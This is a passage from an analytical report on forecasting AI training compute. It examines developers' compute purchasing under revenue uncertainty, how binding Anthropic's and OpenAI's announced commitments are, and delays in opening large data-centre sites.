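Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same problem from the buyer's side at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes him on the "real dilemma" companies face when paying for data centres that take years to set up, because they don't know how quickly AI's economic value will grow.

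According to the Sources newsletter's *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion. He did not know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, a range he called a "cone of uncertainty". Because data centres take one to two years to build, Anthropic already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. It would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little and might go bankrupt if it bought too much. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei also expected new chips to arrive quickly and reduce the value of older ones, which makes the timing of a purchase matter more.

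Anthropic's policy was to buy an amount of compute it could afford even in "the 10th percentile scenario", in which revenue is so low that only one outcome in ten would be worse. Profit margins determine how much room for error this leaves. Amodei said some unnamed competitors were "YOLOing", or betting recklessly, though he had a commercial reason to present Anthropic as more careful.

Amodei worked through the numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute to start in late 2027, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen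 if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late. He concluded that he could plan for revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars but not trillions, even though part of him thought the tenfold growth might continue.

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than tenfold a year. By May 2026 its annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion, about twice what tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would have given by then. The company signed large new deals with Amazon and Google in April, then rented Colossus 1 from xAI, perhaps at a high premium. Its compute spending was reportedly expected to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

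A researcher who had read every Anthropic contract in December 2025 would not have found the Colossus deal, because the two companies had not yet agreed to it. The deal changed who could train on chips that were already running, and it did not add to the world's supply. So even in the near term, data centre construction forecasts total compute better than it forecasts any one developer's share.

Amodei's account also suggests that forecasters should not treat every company's commitments alike. A developer's contracts are probably near the low end of what it will use if it signs only for what it could afford in a bad year, but they may be near the high end if it signs for what it hopes to need. Outsiders seldom know which policy a company follows, and the policy may change with the next round of funding.

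Demand also affects how a developer uses compute it has already bought. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to research and training, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the company can use the spare chips to train stronger models, but it makes less profit or a loss. If demand is higher, it earns more but has less compute for research.

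Weak demand could lead to larger training runs in the short term, because a company can train on chips that its customers are not using. Over several years, it would lead to smaller ones, because the company would have less money and less reason to build its next system. A forecaster who knew a company's 2027 revenue in advance could still misjudge its effect on training compute by applying it to the wrong year.

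### Trends, probabilities and builders' plans

One reply is that totals can follow a trend even when nobody has made the individual decisions. Amodei relied on this himself. He could not say what Anthropic would earn in a year's time, but he estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026, with the amount roughly tripling each year to perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Totals are often steadier than their parts. For example, when xAI had more compute than it needed, Anthropic took over the surplus, and the industry's total did not change.

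This works less well if the companies all make the same mistake. A large share of the spending depends on customers continuing to buy more from a few developers, so disappointing sales at OpenAI and Anthropic would affect Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia together. The trend is also recent. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then settled at growth of about 70% a year, so an extrapolation from 2022 would have missed the start of the boom. Epoch AI says that there is not yet enough data on OpenAI and the industry for stable trend lines, and that there is "no guarantee" that capital expenditure will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

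Extrapolations of supply can disagree widely too. Amodei's figures add up to more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity by the end of 2029, while the Europe 2031 scenario projects a world total of about 370 gigawatts two years later.

In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov describes the long-run improvement in chips' price-performance as an anchor, "something concrete to adjust predictions around", and adds that using an anchor does not require confidence in it. Forecasters can treat investment the same way, starting from recent growth in spending and adjusting for reasons to expect more or less, without claiming that the trend will hold.

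"Not knowable" is also too strong if it means that forecasters cannot assign probabilities to future investment. Amodei's policy of planning for the 10th percentile requires some idea of the whole distribution. He told Patel that he saw about an even chance of AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and a chance of 95% or more within ten. He found it hard to imagine AI revenue staying below trillions of dollars until 2030. Nesov likewise called certain training runs "very unlikely" in the same comments that describe other things as unknowable.

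These probabilities rest largely on judgement, because there has been only one boom in AI data centres and it has not yet ended. Given the same evidence, one careful forecaster could give continued growth a 30% chance and another 70%. The argument from undecided investment is a good reason to expect such disagreement and to distrust narrow ranges, but a weaker reason to refuse to forecast.

Another reply is that builders' preparations show what they expect. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

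The companies have been much less exact about their spending after 2026. Their guidance for 2026 was a combined $720–740 billion in October, up from at least $640 billion in January. For 2027 they had offered only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of 35 to 39%. The same phrases would also fit growth of 84%, which would bring the total to more than $1.3 trillion. The guidance makes a fall in spending in 2027 unlikely, but it does not show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

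Investment in chip factories provides earlier evidence because factories take longer to expand. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, and that a new factory takes four to five years. Manufacturers therefore have to decide in 2026 and 2027 how many chips they will be able to make in 2029 and 2030. These decisions are better evidence for an upper limit than for a central forecast, because the chips for very large systems will not exist unless manufacturers expand, but manufacturers that expand may have misjudged demand. They also base their plans partly on what AI companies tell them, so their optimism is not independent of their customers'.

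### An illustration with two branches

Growth in training compute after 2028 depends heavily on whether companies keep raising their budgets, which they have yet to decide. *Slowdown After 2028* considers a 5e28 FLOP run possible in 2028 on a $140 billion training system. If budgets kept rising from there, training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year, about the rate since 2022. If budgets stopped rising and only price-performance improved, it would grow 1.4-fold a year. These numbers are illustrative, and the starting point is itself uncertain.

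| | Budgets keep rising | Budgets stop rising |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2028 | 5e28 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |
| Largest run in 2029 | 1.8e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| Largest run in 2030 | 6e29 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP |
| Cost of the 2030 training system | about $770 billion | about $140 billion |

After two years, the branches differ by a factor of about six. A forecaster who considers them equally likely could take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.4e29 FLOP. That is 2.5 times too low if budgets keep rising and 2.5 times too high if they stop rising. If a government were considering a rule for training runs above 2e29 FLOP, the midpoint forecast would put the largest model of 2030 just over the threshold. The model would actually be at three times the threshold if budgets keep rising and at half of it if they stop.

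Publishing only a single number also hides what forecasters disagree about. The ordinary average of the two branches is 3.6e29 FLOP if each has a 50% chance, and 4.6e29 FLOP if continued growth has a 70% chance. Readers may think that two forecasters who publish these averages disagree about chips or electricity, when they disagree only about how likely investors are to keep paying.

A conditional forecast avoids both problems by stating each branch's result and probability separately. Readers can substitute their own probability and revise it as evidence arrives. A $770 billion training system for 2030 would require land, power contracts and chip orders well before then. If no developer has begun to assemble them by early 2029, the higher branch can probably be ruled out.

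Some forecasts are already conditional in this way. Whitfill and colleagues give separate dates for each path of compute, and Nesov predicts a slowdown only if AI falls short of transformative commercial success. Nesov did not particularly expect that shortfall but could not confidently rule it out.

Investment could also end up between the two branches. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 would take about 3e29 FLOP, close to the central number. How likely this is depends on feedback between revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises economic output, which then pays for more compute and data. If this loop is strong, middling outcomes are less likely, because early success leads to more spending and further success, while early disappointment leads to cuts. If it is weak, a single number with a wide range would work almost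 as well as two branches.

The lower branch might also be too low at first. Nesov expects that a slump would hurt cloud companies most, because they would own more data centres than their customers needed. Compute would then be cheap to rent, so a developer that still had money could assemble a larger training system for the same budget.

### Forecasts and laws that change the outcome

Forecasts of investment can help to bring about what they predict. When Amodei asked Patel whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than buying $300 billion, Patel said yes, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. A developer that believes a forecast of rapid growth may buy more to keep up, and a lender that believes a forecast of a glut may refuse to finance the next data centre.

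Forecasts do not always have this power. In early 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI reports that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If the manufacturers had believed in demand on that scale and started building new factories, these would have been ready in about 2028 or 2029. Their doubts have therefore helped to limit how many chips developers will be able to buy in those years.

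Governments and courts could break the trend even if investors want it to continue. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 excludes the possibility of "serious 'pacing'" of the AI market. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow AI deployment even if the technical conditions for rapid acceleration are met. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that nonprofits in California had asked a court to bar five groups of developers from developing or deploying more capable systems.

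A law or an agreed pause would also weaken the link between spending and training compute. If it banned only very large training runs, companies could keep building data centres to serve customers, and spending might rise for years while the largest run stayed the same size. If the ban ended, developers could quickly start much larger runs on hardware they already had, and training compute would jump without new investment.

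## How binding the announced commitments are

Forecasts for the next two or three years rely on deals that companies have announced, but some deals bind companies much more firmly than others. News reports often give a chief executive's remark the same prominence as an enforceable contract. The table ranks eight kinds of statement from least to most binding.

| Kind of statement | What holds the company to it | What a forecaster can infer |
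|---|---|---|
| Speech or press release | Reputation | The scale the company hopes to reach |
| Letter of intent | At most, a duty to negotiate | Who may work together, and on what scale |
| Guidance | Shareholders' expectations | Spending over the next year or so |
| Framework deal with options | Agreed terms, but the buyer chooses the volume later | How much the buyer could take if it wanted to |
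| Contract with an exit clause | Payment until the notice period ends | Capacity up to the earliest exit date |
| Lease not yet commenced | A signed lease, if the landlord delivers | Sites and power some years ahead |
| Contract payable whether or not the buyer uses the capacity | A minimum payment, if the supplier delivers | A floor under spending |
| Money spent | Nothing is left to decide | Hardware that exists or will soon |

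This order reflects legal force, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. Guidance is not legally binding and companies revise it often, but the executives who issue it know what they have ordered for the coming year. It can therefore predict next year's computing better than a 20-year electricity contract, which a company must keep paying regardless of which chips it runs.

A letter of intent records that two companies mean to negotiate, but it seldom obliges either to sign anything further. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, announced in September 2025, was set out in such a letter, and in 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion instead. A forecast that counted the full amount as data centre funding would have been $70 billion too high. The letter was a better guide to how much capacity OpenAI wanted than to who would pay for it. OpenAI's capacity did not shrink in proportion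 to the investment, and it still passed its 10-gigawatt Stargate target, with much of that capacity at sites that partners such as Oracle pay to equip.

In a framework deal, the two sides settle some terms and leave the quantity for later. Anthropic's plans for Google's TPU chips are similar. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to take $125–150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031 but leaves it out of its table of obligations. A forecaster can treat this as capacity that Anthropic will probably be able to get, without assuming that Anthropic has already ordered it.

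Even the money already spent is easy to misread when a developer rents its computers, because capital expenditure can be a small part of it. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, while its expense for compute and infrastructure, most of it paid to other companies, was $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's Form S-1 provides the most detailed public evidence about any developer's commitments. A company files this registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over material errors in it, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in the first version, filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term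 compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion.

While Anthropic was preparing its share sale, its minimum commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two versions of its registration statement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carried the usual warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, when Anthropic (2026) also announced the price of its shares.

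The amounts below show how much of the $900.9 billion falls due in each period. They come from the 10 November amendment, as EconoTimes reported it, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

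Half of the total is therefore almost no help in forecasting training runs before 2031, and little help in forecasting the chips that Anthropic will use after that. Anthropic's leases of equipment from Broadcom run for five years, but some of its contracts for dedicated power and data centres run for 20, during which a building could house several generations of chips.

Anthropic deliberately separates decisions about data centre capacity from decisions about chips. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has partners house them in dedicated facilities. It aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). At the end of June 2026, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. The leases were to begin between 2026 and 2028.

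A lease goes on a company's balance sheet when the tenant gets access to the building or equipment, so a signed lease on an unfinished site appears only in the notes to the accounts. Such a lease is good evidence of where a developer expects to have power. If it covers only the building, however, the hardware is still to come, and it makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a gigawatt in Epoch AI's breakdown.

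### What Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity

Anthropic's firmest promises are to three cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum amounts:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
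| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or any block of capacity that it has not delivered |

The contracts with Google and Amazon both include a true-up, a clause requiring a customer that spends less than the minimum to pay the shortfall. Spread evenly over the life of each contract, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year. They make up 31% of the total in the 2 November version.

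Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts also have take-or-pay terms, so it owes payments under them regardless of use. Under these contracts it bears the cost of fuel, with no upper limit. If natural gas became more expensive, Anthropic's spending would rise without any increase in computing, and a forecaster who converted those dollars into chips would overestimate its capacity.

Other parts of the total are much less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to one-sided termination rights or to conditions that the parties must meet first. A supplier may still need financing, a site or regulatory approval. For example, the cloud company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to another cloud company, Lambda,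 lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility.

These conditions mostly affect later years. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, of which only $4.3 billion was conditional or terminable. The other $209.5 billion in conditional or terminable payments falls due after September 2027. The contracts are therefore firm for about a year, after which uncertainty about whether suppliers can deliver grows quickly.

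### Why the press totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from less than $500 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because journalists and analysts added up different things. Before the filing, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted the deals known at the time.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune on the day of the filing, reported at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. The $475 billion included $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which equals the three minimums in the October version plus the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might pay SpaceXAI. Kahn's total therefore assumes that nobody uses the exit clause in the SpaceXAI contracts.

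Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the company's planned spending at $542–567 billion by adding $417 billion of deals to $125–150 billion of TPU computing. As a measure of Anthropic's obligations, this total is too low because it omits many leases, and too high because it includes the TPU computing, which Anthropic does not list as an obligation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion from the same document two days later.

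The November total is a better figure than the sum of the separate categories because it covers purchase commitments and leases together, including those that Anthropic signed after 30 September. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and it then added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. These sum to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures overlap.

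### The exit clause in the SpaceX contracts

SpaceX first disclosed the terms of its deal with Anthropic in a share filing in May 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing at the two Colossus sites, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (filing reproduced in part in Willison, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). In June, SpaceX added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. The deal could therefore end about six months after it started at the earliest, when Anthropic would have paid at most $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the total.

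The two companies have since enlarged the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's October filing describes spending of up to $120.5 billion on terms that extend into 2029. The monthly payment rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The deal is now split into separate agreements with fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, after which either side can again leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. If it did, it would pay at most $25 billion over the eight months from October 2026 to the end of May 2027, about a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

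A forecaster should therefore use $25 billion as the firm amount and treat the rest as likely only while both companies want to continue. Anthropic has a financial reason to leave. In June, SpaceX put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips, which at $1.25 billion a month is $5.27 per chip-hour. Multi-year contracts for GB200s cost about $3.30 per chip-hour the previous year. Even allowing for the 30% rise in rental prices during 2026, Anthropic was paying a premium, and many of the Colossus chips are older and slower than GB200s.

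Anthropic attributes much of its third-quarter operating loss to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It does not name the supplier of its most expensive capacity, but SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, also paid about $5.0 billion that quarter. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as this becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to give up the SpaceX agreements first.

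SpaceX might end the agreements before Anthropic does, since it also trains its own models. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. When the SEC's staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the agreements, SpaceX's lawyers replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. In either case, Anthropic could train less, but the chips would stay in use.

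The exit clause appears to add uncertainty beyond the $213.8 billion that Anthropic classes as conditional or terminable. At the full rate, payments to SpaceX from June to September 2027 would total about $12.4 billion, all of it after the earliest exit dates. Yet only $4.3 billion of the conditional category falls due by the end of that September. At least some of the SpaceX money must therefore be elsewhere in the total or outside it, perhaps because neither company can leave until 2027.

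### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI has published no comparable filing, and the totals reported for it mix contracts with plans. In November 2025, Sam Altman said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion for compute by 2030. In July, press reports put its plans at $750 billion. A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal projected $856 billion for compute and infrastructure between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times reported on the presentation in September.

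The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, so the difference between them does not show that planned spending fell by more than half. The table gives three of the figures per year, assuming that the February target also covers the five years from 2026 to 2030.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (November 2025) | Commitments, as Altman described them | About 8 years | $175 billion |
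| About $600 billion (February 2026) | Target for compute | 5 years | $120 billion |
| $856 billion (July 2026) | Projected compute and infrastructure | 5 years | $171 billion |

On this basis, the July projection is almost the same as Altman's figure from 2025, and the February target is about 30% lower than either. Part of the increase since February may also reflect a change in definition. Stan points out that the February figure was for compute, while the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure, which could include buildings or equipment that the February figure left out.

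OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. If its spending then grows by the same factor every year, a total of $600 billion by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 1.45-fold a year, reaching around $220 billion in 2030. A total of $856 billion requires about 1.65-fold a year, reaching around $365 billion. OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled in 2026, so even the larger plan implies a marked slowdown in spending growth, unless the company expects to exceed that plan.

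OpenAI's plan is useful evidence for the debate about growth after 2028, though it reflects only the company's view at one moment. The planned total rose by 43% in five months while the end date stayed the same. Another revision of that size would raise the total above $1.2 trillion and the implied growth to almost twofold a year.

In November, the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's contracts and got a total of $614 billion. This is close to the February target, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm the target, because a contract total can include payments after 2030 and a spending plan can include capacity that nobody has agreed to supply.

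If Bernstein found every contract, OpenAI had signed for at most $614 billion of the $856 billion it planned to spend under the July projection. Even if it had already paid about $50 billion in 2026, at least a fifth of the planned spending was still not under contract. That share would be larger if some of the contracts run past 2030. OpenAI could cancel the uncontracted spending without breaking any agreement.

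Anthropic's contracts are more likely to understate what it will use, because its policy is to plan its purchases for a bad year. It says in its filing that it has underestimated its need for compute in the past and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

### Commitments as a floor

Commitments can be used as a lower limit on future spending, because companies must pay at least some of them. This works well for Anthropic over the next year. Excluding the conditional amount, it expected to pay $65.5 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, while its third-quarter expense for compute and infrastructure was equivalent to $39.5 billion a year. Its spending should therefore rise by about two-thirds even if it signs no further contracts.

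The exit clause weakens this floor slightly. If the $65.5 billion includes payments to SpaceX after the earliest exit dates, cancelling both agreements could lower it by around $15 billion, which would still leave it more than a quarter above the current rate.

At $3.30 per chip-hour, $65.5 billion would rent 2.3 million GB200s for a year, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's whole fleet at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The actual increase will be smaller than these figures suggest, because short-term capacity costs more and part of the money pays for buildings and electricity. The floor also applies to spending on all kinds of compute, and Anthropic can use as much of it as it likes to serve customers.

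Anthropic's contracts guarantee much less spending after 2027. Its obligations from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average $117 billion a year, but as much as $209.5 billion of that period's $381 billion could be conditional or terminable. Without that $209.5 billion, the remaining payments would average about $53 billion a year, less than Anthropic owes in the first 12 months. Existing contracts therefore don't guarantee that its spending will keep growing after 2027. The true minimum is probably between $53 billion and $117 billion a year, because some conditional contracts run beyond 2030 and many suppliers will meet their conditions.

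All of this assumes that Anthropic can pay. Most of its customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice, so a fall in demand could force it to renegotiate even contracts that have no exit clause. If Anthropic were struggling to pay, a supplier might prefer a smaller payment to none, particularly if other companies wanted the capacity.

### Commitments as a soft ceiling

Commitments can also serve as a rough upper limit on near-term compute, since capacity that nobody has ordered is very unlikely to arrive in time. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Anything it orders in December 2026 would arrive between December 2027 and June 2028, so its existing contracts should cover nearly everything it can use in 2027.

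Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a strong counterexample. Its filing lists $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases not yet commenced at the end of 2025, spread over many years. It made its first agreement with SpaceX in May 2026. In the third quarter, short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. If most of that was for SpaceX's capacity, as the matching payments suggest, roughly half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending that quarter went on capacity it had not contracted for nine months earlier.

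A developer's contracts limit its training compute only if no one else has chips to spare. The largest training run may belong to a developer that rents extra capacity at short notice, so a forecaster who adds up each company's contracts could underestimate that run even if their estimate of the industry's total is correct.

The ceiling is firmer for the industry as a whole, where the relevant commitments are made by the companies that buy the hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than the combined capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected for all of 2026. Alphabet's total overlaps with Anthropic's because Anthropic has committed to rent some of the computers that Alphabet has committed to buy.

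Epoch AI puts the cost of computing equipment at Abilene at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $924 billion would buy about 24 gigawatts. This is an upper limit at that price, because purchase commitments can also cover energy, network capacity and services that add no chips. Google's TPUs cost less than Nvidia's chips, so money spent on them could buy more capacity. Without a payment schedule, the total also doesn't show how much is due each year. The $924 billion could be due mostly within two years or over twenty, and the first case would support much larger training runs in 2028.

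A buyer's total commitments show how much it has ordered, but a ceiling also depends on how much more it could order. Alphabet could add to its commitments next quarter and receive the extra chips in time for 2028 if manufacturers had the capacity to make them. Existing orders are therefore most useful as a ceiling for 2027. For 2028, they gradually stop being a ceiling, and chip factory capacity becomes the tighter limit.

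## Whether the money becomes working capacity on time

Money spent on data centres adds to training compute only once chips are running in a building with power. Outsiders can check much of the progress towards that point, and in 2026 they found that companies were building most of the largest sites but often opening them later than planned.

### How outsiders check construction

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and date AI data centres. They follow company announcements, news and social media, and sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were searching for one of Meta's buildings and found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre seen from above has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.

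Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so researchers use them to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Sharper commercial images let them count the fans on cooling units and estimate a site's power, as described earlier. Researchers can also check the air quality permits that diesel generators need, which list the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup.

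For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling method with another figure, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. The method is probably slightly less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same data. The factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives for its power estimates in general is a safer guide to the error.

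The database now includes 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, probably a little under half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI adds a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so the database provides little evidence of how often projects fail before then. Independent checks are also scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how it interprets satellite images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its competing model privately.

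Opening dates are harder to establish than size, because a finished hall looks much the same from above whether or not its chips are running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of Abilene's buildings were probably working. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May, partly because few cars were parked beside them in March. That error of about five weeks doubled the estimate of the site's capacity in April.

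### Three sites compared with their schedules

The table compares earlier forecasts for three sites with the latest entries in Epoch AI's database. The Abilene forecast came from Crusoe, the site's developer, and the others from Epoch AI.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Forecast opening | Latest date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, all eight buildings | March 2025 | Mid-2026 | 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months |
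| Fairwater, first phase | November 2025 | March 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 1 month |
| Fairwater, whole site | November 2025 | September 2027 | May 2028 (estimate) | 8 months |
| Hyperion, first phase | November 2025 | January 2028 | End of 2028 (estimate) | 11 months |

At Abilene, Crusoe (2025) expected to connect power to the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish the other six by mid-2026. The first two were not fully operational until late September and late December 2025. By March 2026, Crusoe (2026) expected to finish the rest by the end of the year. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI estimated one based on how long an earlier building had taken from a similar stage of construction.

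Microsoft said in September 2025 that it would start running hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips at Fairwater in early 2026, according to heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"*. It announced the opening of the first building on 16 April. The rest of the site has been delayed further. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025 and has since redesigned it. In *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI expects the second building in February 2027 and allows two years for the other nine from when the land was graded in May 2026. The projected size of the finished site has also fallen, from about 5 million H100-equivalents to 4.5 million.

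At Hyperion, in Louisiana, electricity is the likely cause of the delay. A satellite image from September 2026 shows three finished buildings with nearly all their cooling installed, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts no computing there until the end of 2028, when the local utility plans to have two gas plants running beside the campus. The rest of the site's planned computing, nearly half of the total, must wait for another plant in 2029. Fitzgerald reports that Meta starts paying to lease its Louisiana facilities in 2029, which fits the later schedule. But Epoch AI's forecast assumes the buildings will open when the gas plants do, and Meta could start earlier if it found temporary power.

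Hyperion's new date removes one reason to expect continued growth. The trend that Pilz and colleagues found implies a system of 3 million H100-equivalents in June 2028, and Epoch AI previously expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Fairwater could still keep growth on trend, with 4.5 million in May 2028, but a further delay of a month or two would make it late too.

### What causes the delays

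Connecting a site to the grid can take years, so builders increasingly generate their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will have gas plants. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that projects that generate some or all of their power on site make up less than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity. Sites that rely on the grid can still be delayed by it. In October 2026, Second Order by TKN's newsletter *AI Data Centers Stack* reported that the Australian company NEXTDC had removed contracts worth about A$140 million from its guidance after work on a power line stalled.

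Developers who generate power on site, as at Hyperion, wait for turbines and electrical equipment instead of the grid. Oracle warned partners in September 2026 that power might arrive late at a site in New Mexico, although it kept the planned opening date. Stargate's New Mexico site, where Oracle is to own the chips, is designed to run on its own gas plants. Transformers are another bottleneck. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects circuits. If those figures are right, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive between May and September 2029, so the developer of a site due to open in 2028 would need to have ordered its transformers already.

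Shortages of chip packaging and memory limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they affect every buyer at once and may never show up as construction delays. Satellites can't detect them either. The 30% rise in chip rental prices during 2026 is evidence that working chips were scarce, but it doesn't show whether packaging, memory or electricity was the limit.

Local opposition has grown quickly, though the published counts measure different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays, while McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Relae that cover only cancellations. 정's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (2026), a Korean news article, reports a broader Financial Times count that includes problems with power and finance.

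| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | US projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | US projects cancelled after local opposition | 16, worth about $64 billion |
| Financial Times | 2026 to mid-October | Large US projects delayed, withdrawn or refused approval, for any reason | At least 47 |

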